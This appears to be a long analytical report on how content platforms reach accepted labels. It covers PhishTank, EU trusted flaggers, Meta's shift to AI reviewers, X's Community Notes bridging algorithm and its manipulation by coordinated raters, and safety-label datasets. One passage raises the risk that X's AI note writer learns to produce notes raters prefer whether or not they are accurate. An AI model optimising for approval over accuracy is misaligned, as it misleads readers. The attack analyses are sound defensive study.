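Calculating a separate false-positive rate for each user would expose someone who always votes "phishing", but the rate would be based only on votes on harmless sites, which would be about three in every 100. PhishTank could have solved this by adding more harmless sites as test items. Moore and Clayton suggested relying only on the moderators during a suspected attack, since moderators already cast most of the votes.

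A crowd can be useful even when it relies heavily on a few users. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found similarly uneven participation in Web of Trust, a service where users rated websites. Web of Trust still identified bad sites more comprehensively than three automated services did.

### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

Platforms can also prioritise reports from organisations they expect to be accurate. In 2014 YouTube announced a group of "super flaggers" who could report up to 20 videos at once. A counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police used this status to report material it considered extremist. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarises a European Commission study that identified 47 voluntary schemes for priority reporting. Their organisers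 often chose members by reputation.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned this practice into a legal status. A national regulator can designate an organisation as a *trusted flagger* if it has expertise in some type of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and works accurately and objectively. Platforms must give priority to its *notices*, the Act's term for reports of illegal content, but they still decide whether to remove the content. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that these notices get priority because regulators expect them to be more accurate than an average user's. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by 6 November 2026.

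At the French hotline Point de Contact, experts screen user reports before the hotline notifies platforms. In 2025 it received 122,317 reports and classified 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. If each report concerned one item, the hotline agreed with about 37% of them. It sent 29,640 notices to platforms, which removed 28,800 items, or 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. The removal rate was 99.88% for child protection material but 64% for intimate images shared without consent. This difference may be partly because consent is usually impossible to judge from the image alone.

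Other trusted flaggers have had less success. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal hate speech that the Slovak organisation digiQ reported through channels reserved for experts. The French child protection group e-Enfance (2026) found that more than half of the items it reported on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook stayed online, as did nearly three-quarters of those on X.

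A removal rate is a poor measure of how accurate notices are, because it also depends on how each platform handles them. When digiQ tested the channel for ordinary users, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess content that digiQ considered illegal. TikTok took half an hour, but left nearly 80% of such content up. The channel and the platform may therefore have mattered as much as the quality of the notices. A platform could also reach a removal rate of 100% by accepting every notice without checking it.

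Some totals cannot be turned into a removal rate. The Lithuanian organisation Debunk.org states in its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026) that 1,468 reports led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million advertisements in nine months. Most were linked to fraud, illegal gambling and similar schemes. The average of about 18 pages removed per report shows how much one expert report can achieve, but the figures leave out the reported pages that Meta kept.

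Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed staff at seven trusted flaggers about their work. One organisation spent more than 200 hours applying for the status and requires two people to evaluate each item. Another could submit only 20 web addresses at a time to Meta, and a third said that one platform accepted ten at a time through a link that expired after an hour. One interviewee had sent dozens of notices but thought that fewer than ten appeared in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The status brought no extra funding, so several organisations added the work to their staff's existing duties. Regulators can suspend or revoke the status of flaggers whose notices are inaccurate, but they may struggle to identify those flaggers from such incomplete records.

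Giving some flaggers priority can also put pressure on the platform's own judgement. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek trusted-flagger status and be able to ask national authorities to order removals. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw these powers, because platforms might treat the agency's notices as orders. The Commission's own draft guidelines, published in May and still not final in mid-November, recommend keeping the two roles separate. If a platform removes whatever a powerful flagger reports, the flagger's opinion becomes the accepted label and the platform's review adds no information.

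### Penalties for unfounded notices

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded notices, and then to suspend processing of their notices. Platforms must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of everything the person has filed, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intention. Considering both the number and the share avoids PhishTank's problem of penalising the most active contributor for a small proportion of mistakes.

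Platforms rarely use this power. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of the platforms' own figures, counts 438 suspensions for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025. In the same period, platforms imposed 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints, which are mostly appeals against moderation decisions. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of those suspensions.

The 438 suspensions do not show that false reporting is rare. A platform can quietly give less weight to users' reports instead of suspending them, and a campaign that uses many accounts may file only one notice from each. Platforms may also apply the rule badly. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other group of duties, and it singles out the articles on appeals, trusted flaggers and misuse.

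## Paid moderators and AI reviewers at Meta

A platform that receives more reports than it can check carefully must decide how many judgements a removal needs and who should make them. Meta has changed both since January 2025. Meta is the best-documented large case, although most of the figures come from the company itself.

Meta already required extra reviews for some posts. *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes two procedures. Dynamic Multi Review sends a case to more reviewers for a majority vote, and requires more votes when a post is spreading widely or could do serious harm. Cross-check adds reviews before Meta removes a post whose wrongful removal would be especially damaging, such as one by a journalist or a large advertiser. For accounts on a special list (about 660,000 entries in October 2021), a second team generally looks at a post only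 if the first team finds a violation. One "harmless" verdict can therefore keep the post up, as under a unanimity rule. Cross-check handled several thousand cases a day, a tiny fraction of Meta's removals.

### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require several reviewers to agree on more removals and use AI language models to check some posts a second time before acting. It would also raise the confidence threshold for automated removals. Its automated systems would keep searching for illegal and severe material, but for milder violations Meta would usually wait for a user's report. The company also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and began replacing fact-checkers in the US with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

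Meta said its reason was the number of mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

A second opinion helps less when the second labeller makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 150 of 1,000 planned removals are wrong, and an AI model approves 95% of the correct ones. If it also approves 20% of the wrong ones, precision rises from 85% to 96%. If the same posts mislead the model and it approves 80% of the wrong ones, precision rises only to 87%. In both cases, about 40 real violations stay up.

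Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the post breaks no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but no person will look at a violation that the models wrongly clear.

### What could have halved the mistakes

Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It credited switching off automated systems that made too many errors, giving other classifiers more information, raising confidence thresholds, and requiring multiple layers of review in some cases. It did not publish how much each step contributed. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta also did not explain how it calculated the 50% figure.

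The number of mistaken removals depends on both how many items Meta removes and what share of those removals are wrong. Meta removed about 1.6 billion items worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion in the previous quarter, according to Particle News' *Meta’s free expression shift slashes content takedowns as harmful posts increase*. If US removals also fell by a third, mistakes would have fallen by a third with no improvement in accuracy. To halve the number of mistakes, the share of wrong removals would then have had to fall by only a quarter, say from 15% to 11%.

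Nearly half of that worldwide drop was in spam, but removals fell in other categories too. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and those for bullying and harassment from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that mistakes fell because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

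A platform can also lower its error rate without its reviewers becoming more accurate, by removing fewer posts in the hardest categories. Suppose half of its removals are for severe violations, where 5% are wrong, and half are for mild ones, where 25% are wrong. Overall, 15% are wrong. If the platform stops making three-quarters of the mild removals, the error rate falls to 9% and the number of mistakes falls by 62.5%.

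Using several reviewers per post may well have helped, but the published figures are consistent with either a large effect or almost none. Meta could measure the effect by randomly assigning some flagged posts to one reviewer and others to several, then having experts check both groups.

The changes also led to more missed violations. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It rose again in the second quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same cause. Bullying and harassment rose slightly in the first quarter, after a spike in March. Most other categories stayed about level.

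### How Meta measures a mistake

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of removed items to estimate the share that broke a rule. Sometimes two people review an item, and a third breaks any tie. To count wrongful removals, Meta multiplies the number of removals for each type of violation by the share that are wrong, and adds the results. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the types are calculated separately because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. A single precision figure for the whole platform can therefore hide poor accuracy in a small category.

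| Period | Measure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Share of removals that may have been wrong | 10–20% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Change in US mistakes since the previous quarter | About −50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Change in weekly US mistakes since the effort began | Over −75% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Global precision | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram |
| End of June 2026 | Global precision | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram |

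The last two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These rows measure a different quantity from the US figures, so they can't confirm the 75% fall. The share of removals that were wrong has more than halved if it was 20% in December 2024, but has barely changed if it was 10%.

Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Any platform that removes little will do well on that measure. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, which is about 570,000 a day across the two.

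The auditors who check the sample make mistakes too, and these can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose 91% of removals are correct and each auditor has the error rates of the running example, a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Single reviews would give a measured precision of 78%, and two reviews with a tiebreaker would give 86%. But if auditors recognise every violation and wrongly judge 40% of the harmless posts that misled the first reviewer to be violations, a true precision of 85% would be measured as 91%. Meta's explanation doesn't include the auditors' error rates or whether they know that the company has removed the post.

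A change in labelling can substantially alter Meta's prevalence figures. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If that is right and the new labels are correct, the old ones missed about a third of the violations. But because violations are so rare, a few more false positives could have produced the same rise.

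### The move to AI reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught.

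By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of all Meta's requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to have AI handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. People familiar with the plans said the main motive was to save billions of dollars for AI investment, which Meta denies.

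Meta bases its case on tests in which its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose people correctly remove 91 posts and wrongly remove 9. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, AI would correctly remove about 100 and wrongly remove about 8, raising precision from 91% to 93%. That gain would be useful but modest, and Meta would also save a lot of money and expose fewer people to disturbing material.

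Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently beats the current process. That is a better standard than agreement with ordinary reviewers. But Meta has not published the test items, the results by language or the experts' error rate. It has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and test results for one model may not hold for the other.

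Employees give a much less favourable account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews the Guardian published in November 2026. Staff described "skeleton teams", some half their former size, and AI systems that remove harmless posts and miss nuance, especially outside English. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. In June, an insider had told the Financial Times that the rollout had too little oversight for its speed, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

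Both accounts could be true. Suppose 95% of mistakes used to occur in widely spoken languages and 5% in all the others. If AI cuts mistakes by 20% in the first group but increases them by 120% in the second, total mistakes still fall by 13%. The employees' accounts cannot show how often AI makes mistakes, because people who handle complaints mostly see failures, but they do suggest where Meta should publish separate figures.

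The Oversight Board has cautiously welcomed the change. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, see possible benefits for less common languages, for reviewers' well-being and for people whose posts Meta wrongly removes. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they want regular audits, published test results and independent oversight. The Board has had early, confidential access to the new system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In October the Board asked the public how companies should test such systems and when they should pass a case to a person.

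### What fewer human labels take away

Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Those labels go out of date as slang changes and Meta rewrites its rules, and a company with fewer reviewers produces fewer new labels. If it uses AI labels instead, the next model can learn the previous model's mistakes. Having fewer reviewers also leaves systems such as CLARA and Theodon with fewer human votes.

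The remaining human labels may also be unrepresentative. If people review only appeals and cases where the AI has low confidence, they will rarely see posts that it misjudged with high confidence. A second AI model is a weak substitute for a human reviewer, since AI models often make the same errors.

The same problem can affect the measurement of prevalence. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure how much violating material remained. Those reports showed that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The explanation is plausible, but the measuring tools changed as well. In the extreme case, a platform that used the same model to remove violations and measure prevalence would remove everything the model classified as a violation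 and then measure a prevalence of zero, even if the model had missed some violations.

### What sampling audits can restore

A platform can measure its AI's errors at a small fraction of the cost of full review by having auditors label a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's verdict. To estimate a precision of about 91% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, it needs to sample about 3,150 removed posts, however many it removes in total. Three blind reviews of each post would also let it estimate the auditors' own error rates, provided their mistakes are unrelated.

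Separate estimates for each language, accurate to within five percentage points, would require about 126 posts per language, or roughly 10,000 for 80 languages. Reviewing that many seems feasible for Meta, and would test the complaint that its AI does badly outside English. Separate estimates for ten types of violation in each language would require about 100,000 posts.

Frequent audits can also catch sudden failures. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. If wrongful removals double while correct ones stay the same, precision falls from 91% to about 83%. A daily sample of 300 removals would then contain about 50 mistakes instead of the usual 27, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

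Missed violations are harder to audit because they are rare among the posts that the AI labels harmless. A platform can check suspicious posts more often and give each a smaller weight in the estimate. But if it checks only one in 100,000 of the posts that look safest, each violation it finds there counts as 100,000 violations in the estimate, and one or two can change the result.

Audits also do little for the people whose posts the platform removes. A sample of 3,150 removals would uncover about 280 mistakes, while Meta makes hundreds of thousands a day. The company could use those 280 to retrain the AI or switch off a faulty rule, but most of the affected users would still need to appeal.

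### Why overturned appeals overstate the error rate

EU users can take disputes with platforms to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. It began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and now charges platforms a fee for each case, according to RTÉ. It received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, and overturned 74% of the platform decisions whose content it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That figure covers only disputed decisions, so it is not the platforms' overall error rate.

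People are more likely to appeal when they think a platform has made a mistake. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the chance that the author of a wrongly removed post appeals, and b the chance that the author of a correctly removed one does. If the appeals body always decides correctly, the share of appeals it upholds in the author's favour is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

With an error rate of 9%, 10,000 removals include 900 mistakes. If 5% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 0.5% of the other 9,100 do, the appeals body will receive about 45 appeals of each kind and overturn half of the decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, shows that the centre overturned a similar share of the Meta removals it reviewed, 55% on Facebook and 47% on Instagram. These results are compatible with Meta's precision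 of about 91%, but they do not confirm it.

The 74% also includes disputes about posts that platforms left up. In the earlier period, the centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave posts up, compared with 52% of removals. Someone already considered the disputed posts harmful, so these disputes cannot show what share of all posts on a platform were wrongly left up.

The rise from 59% to 74% between the two periods, which overlap by six months, is weak evidence that platforms are getting worse. From April 2026, fraud and scams were the largest source of eligible disputes. In the earlier period, the centre overturned 80% of decisions to leave up such posts, so a larger share of scam cases would raise the average even if platforms' accuracy stayed the same.

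Missing cases make the rate harder to interpret. In the earlier period, the centre made 72% of its decisions by default, ruling for the user without judging the content because the platform had not supplied it. Including these defaults would raise the share of decisions for users from 59% to 88%. In the later period, Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested. The cases that platforms do supply may be easier or harder to defend than the rest.

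Successful appeals are more useful for finding mistakes than for counting them. Those over the Colombian police cartoon pointed to one bad database entry that a small random audit would probably have missed. A platform can group successful appeals by rule, language and AI model, then audit more posts where they cluster. Appeals reveal little about posts that a platform quietly shows to fewer people, because the people who wrote them may not know about it.

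## Community Notes: agreement across opposing viewpoints

Community Notes, which Meta adopted in place of fact-checkers in the US, began at X. A *note* is a correction or missing context that a user writes for a misleading post, usually one or two sentences with a link to a source. Other users rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm uses their ratings to determine whether everyone sees it under the post. The post stays up. Users therefore judge the note rather than the post, and the accepted label is "helpful".

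X, then called Twitter, launched a pilot in January 2021 that displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and to call the other side's posts misleading, so a note could be displayed just because more people from one side had rated it. X therefore replaced the count with a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

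### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits this formula to the ratings:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the generosity of rater u, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. It is positive when the viewpoints are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the part of a rating that could be predicted from partisanship.

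Raters do not state their politics. The algorithm estimates all these values together from the pattern of ratings, and in practice the viewpoint axis usually matches political left and right. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a single note when the raters' values are already known. If you subtract μ and each rater's generosity from their rating, then plot the results against the raters' viewpoints, the slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint. The line's height where the rater's viewpoint is zero is the note's helpfulness.

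Suppose raters on one side all have a viewpoint of 0.5 and those on the other side all have −0.5. Let μ and each rater's generosity both be 0.17, a typical fitted value. A "helpful" rating is then 0.66 above the model's prediction before accounting for the note, and a "not helpful" rating is 0.34 below it. The table shows the results for four notes with 40 ratings each, using X's settings.

| "Helpful" ratings from one side | From the other side | Share "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
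|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0 | 0.46 |
| 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 40 of 40 | No ratings | 100% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.13 |

X requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so only the first note qualifies. The second has as many "helpful" ratings, but nearly all of those ratings come from people whose viewpoint already predicts that rating. The third has no critics, but even an unlimited number of "helpful" ratings from the same side would raise its helpfulness only to 0.29.

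The third result depends on how the algorithm treats a note that only one side has rated. That side's approval could be due to the note's quality or to its politics. The fitting procedure penalises large values for both helpfulness and viewpoint, but the penalty on helpfulness is five times as large, so the algorithm attributes most of the approval to the note's viewpoint.

### The conditions for publication

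The two main conditions are a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Among other safeguards, X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Without this requirement, a note could meet both main conditions even if nobody on one side had rated it. For example, 40 "helpful" ratings from people with a viewpoint of 0.1, slightly to one side of the centre, would give a note a helpfulness of 0.52 and a viewpoint of 0.26.

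A note that meets every condition appears after a short delay. Its status can change until the note is two weeks old, and then locks. Notes that have earned neither "helpful" nor "not helpful" keep the status "Needs More Ratings".

The penalty on helpfulness also makes the algorithm demand more votes. Its effect is the same as giving every note about nine extra ratings that are neither better nor worse than expected. If a note has k real ratings, and their average is r after subtracting μ, generosity and the viewpoint term, then

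helpfulness = r × k / (k + 8.97)

For a note to reach 0.40, its average adjusted rating must be about 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.52 with 30 and 0.44 with 100. A "helpful" rating from a typical rater in the example counts as 0.66, so even a note with unanimous support from both sides would need 14 ratings. A "helpful" rating from a stricter rater counts for more, so some notes qualify sooner.

This protects X against publishing a note based on a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but a note may never receive the extra ratings it needs. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them had an average adjusted rating above 0.40, so they would have qualified if enough similar ratings had followed. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

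Under this formula, a "helpful" rating can even hurt a note. Each new rating raises the total that the note needs by 0.40, but a "helpful" rating from a generous rater, for whom the model predicts a rating of 0.7, adds only 0.3. A note just above the threshold could fall below it after such a rating.

### Few notes, and late ones

Of the notes written on X between January 2024 and June 2026, 9.4% reached the public and 87.1% were still undecided, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). The published share has broadly declined since May 2024. At Meta, which uses a similar algorithm, only 6% of more than 15,000 notes had appeared by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*.

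These percentages understate coverage in one way, because many posts attract several notes but need only one good one. Some notes also argue that a post needs no correction. Mohammadi and colleagues counted posts instead and found that 13.55% of those with at least one proposed note ever had one published. One post by Donald Trump attracted 90 notes, none of which the algorithm had accepted. These figures exclude misleading posts for which nobody wrote a note.

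The notes that do appear are delayed by 26 hours on average. Laprevotte counts this delay from the publication of the post, but Mohammadi and colleagues, who calculated it, describe it as the time from the writing of the note, in which case readers wait even longer. They also cite Renault and co-authors, who found a shorter average of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Renault and co-authors also found that a note cuts reposts by nearly half. If reposts accumulate at the same rate as the audience, a note that appears at that point prevents only about a tenth of the total.

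### How good the published notes are

The evidence on accuracy is more favourable. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. Writers of such notes can often cite medical authorities, so the result is weak evidence for the accuracy of notes on disputed political claims, where agreement across viewpoints is also harder to reach. The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, and raters with opposing viewpoints can make the same mistake.

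Nobody knows how many good notes X fails to publish, because counting them would require a verdict on every undecided note. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated the proportion by simulating notes and raters with known true values. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the simulated notes had as few ratings as real ones often do, it failed to publish at least 30% to 40%, and over 80% when raters varied widely in generosity. Missing ratings therefore seem to account for more of the unpublished helpful notes than the formula itself.

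In the sparse simulation, 30% to 40% of the published notes also fell short of the standard, even under favourable conditions. Most of these must have fallen only slightly short, because the average helpfulness of published notes was only about 1% below that of the notes that deserved publication. The simulation used X's core model without all of its later safeguards, so its error rates are not estimates for X today.

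A single viewpoint axis can also misrepresent a society. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) warns that where politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste all divide people, the algorithm may find agreement across the wrong division. Two rival parties from the same ethnic majority could agree on a misleading note about a minority, and their agreement would count in the note's favour. Adding more axes may not solve this, because Selvam and colleagues point out that the extra axes might capture differences in taste, such as humour or writing style, and agreement across those would mean little.

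### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to publish more notes without waiting for so many ratings. The rule compares the ratings of a new note with those of notes that X has already published, using four measures for each side:

- how strongly its raters supported the note, relative to how they usually rate
- how strongly they opposed it
- how many of them rated it
- how many of those were far from the centre.

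A new note beats an earlier one if, across eight measures, it has no more opposition and no less of everything else. The rule publishes a note only if it beats at least five that X published, no note that X rated "not helpful" beats it, and its total support is worth about eight typical ratings. The note must also still pass when one imaginary, maximally unfavourable rating is added on either side. The rule compares only the strength of the ratings, so the earlier notes can be about any subject.

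Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public data in chronological order. The precedents were notes from before 10 November 2025, and the test covered 857,256 notes from then until the end of August 2026.

| | Notes published | Share "helpful" among sampled raters |
|---|---|---|
| By both X and the rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| By X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| By the rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

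The rule recovered 75.4% of the notes X published. If X kept its own decisions and added the rule's, it would publish 14.9% of notes instead of 10.7%. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. The average is higher because the rule saved the most time on the slowest notes.

The last column comes from users whom X had asked to rate notes at random. Laprevotte kept their ratings out of the rule so they could be used to test it. By this measure, the added notes are about as good as those that only X published, but worse than X's published notes as a whole, which scored 90.8%. X's core model had firmly rejected about 12,900 of the additions. Of the notes the rule added before their status locked, 34% no longer passed once all the ratings were in. Waiting until the lock would leave 22,351 additions with a score of 91.0%, but would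 lose the gain in speed.

A replay cannot show what would happen if X used the rule, because publishing a note brings it more readers and ratings, which could confirm or reverse the decision. The sampled raters' scores cover only notes that at least three of them rated, and they measure helpfulness, not accuracy. Laprevotte also justifies using one imaginary hostile rating by its results in the same replay, which may make the rule look slightly better than it would on new notes. X could test the rule by applying it to a random selection of posts and having experts check the added notes.

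### Coordinated minorities

Requiring agreement from both sides stops a large group from publishing notes on its own, but makes it easier for a small group to block a note. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters marked down helpful notes that favoured one side. A group making up 5% to 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were, could suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes with little effect on other notes. X discards ratings from people who often disagree with the final outcomes, but a large enough group changes those outcomes, so its members appear reliable.

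Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 users who rate at least one note in a month, so a campaign involving five per cent of raters would need some 30,000 accounts. Targeting a single note takes far fewer. Laprevotte used an approximate copy of X's core model to simulate attacks by established accounts on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 undecided ones.

| Attack | Core model alone | With the precedent rule added |
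|---|---|---|
| One account suppresses a published note | 24% | 6% |
| Five accounts suppress a published note | 66% | 53% |
| Five accounts get an undecided note published | 4% | 18% |

Suppression is easy because many published notes only just qualify for publication. Their median helpfulness in Laprevotte's copy of the model was 0.416. The precedent rule gives such notes a second route to publication, which makes them harder to suppress but also gives attackers another way to publish their own notes.

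Attackers can also fake agreement by using accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring half of notes over the threshold. The calculation covers only the core model, and X has other defences, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together.

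In response to the finding, X began to calculate a second score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X does not show the note. Attackers can choose which notes to rate but not which ones X will ask them about, so they would need about a hundred times as many accounts if X asked 1% of users about a given note.

Meta has published much less about its defences. The Oversight Board recommended that the company at first leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, because Meta had not yet shown that its safeguards would work there.

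### AI writers and the supply of human ratings

AI has made notes quick to write. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts notes on health misinformation in under two minutes on average. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, but people still provide all the ratings. The same volunteers therefore have to divide their attention among more notes.

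X's own AI writer has become the largest source of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. On average, each note it proposed received about 40% as many ratings as a note from anyone else. The number of notes published per day rose by 86% in the year after X allowed AI writers. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

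The system avoids wasting ratings by skipping posts that too few people are likely to see. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be published, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. The system also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. X further reduces wasted ratings by limiting how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its record. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

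These measures have drawbacks that Miller and colleagues, who all work on the system, did not quantify. Three early raters may not represent everyone who would have rated a note, so some deleted notes may have deserved publication. X also trained the AI writer on what contributors had previously found helpful. If it learns to produce notes that raters prefer, more of its notes will be published whether or not they become more accurate, so it is worth repeating expert checks, like the one on COVID-19 notes, for AI-written notes.

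Asking people to improve AI drafts takes more of their attention. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI model drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The revisions generally made notes more helpful, but X published collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a key reason. X treats each revision as a new note, which divides the ratings among more notes. On average, a version received about 11 ratings and suggestions, just over the ten ratings a note needs in practice.

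## Labels for training AI safety systems

AI developers also need accepted labels, for instance to train and test *guard models*. These classifiers check a user's prompt before the chatbot answers it, or the answer before the user sees it.

Developers need three kinds of label. A prompt label records whether the user is asking for something harmful, and a response label records whether the chatbot's answer is harmful. The two can differ because a refusal is a safe response to a harmful prompt. For the third kind, a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the safer one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give higher-scoring ones.

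### How published datasets settle on a label

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired more than 70 crowdworkers to label answers to deliberately provocative questions. In the first version of the dataset, one person labelled each of 30,207 question-answer pairs. The larger version contains 333,963 labelled entries but only 99,734 distinct pairs, or about 3.3 labels per pair. These counts suggest that the larger version keeps each person's verdict as a separate record, so a classifier can be trained on the same pair marked both safe and unsafe.

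The crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. They agreed only 61% of the time on which response was less harmful, and random choices would have given about 50%. Pairwise comparisons are therefore much noisier than safe-or-unsafe labels in this dataset.

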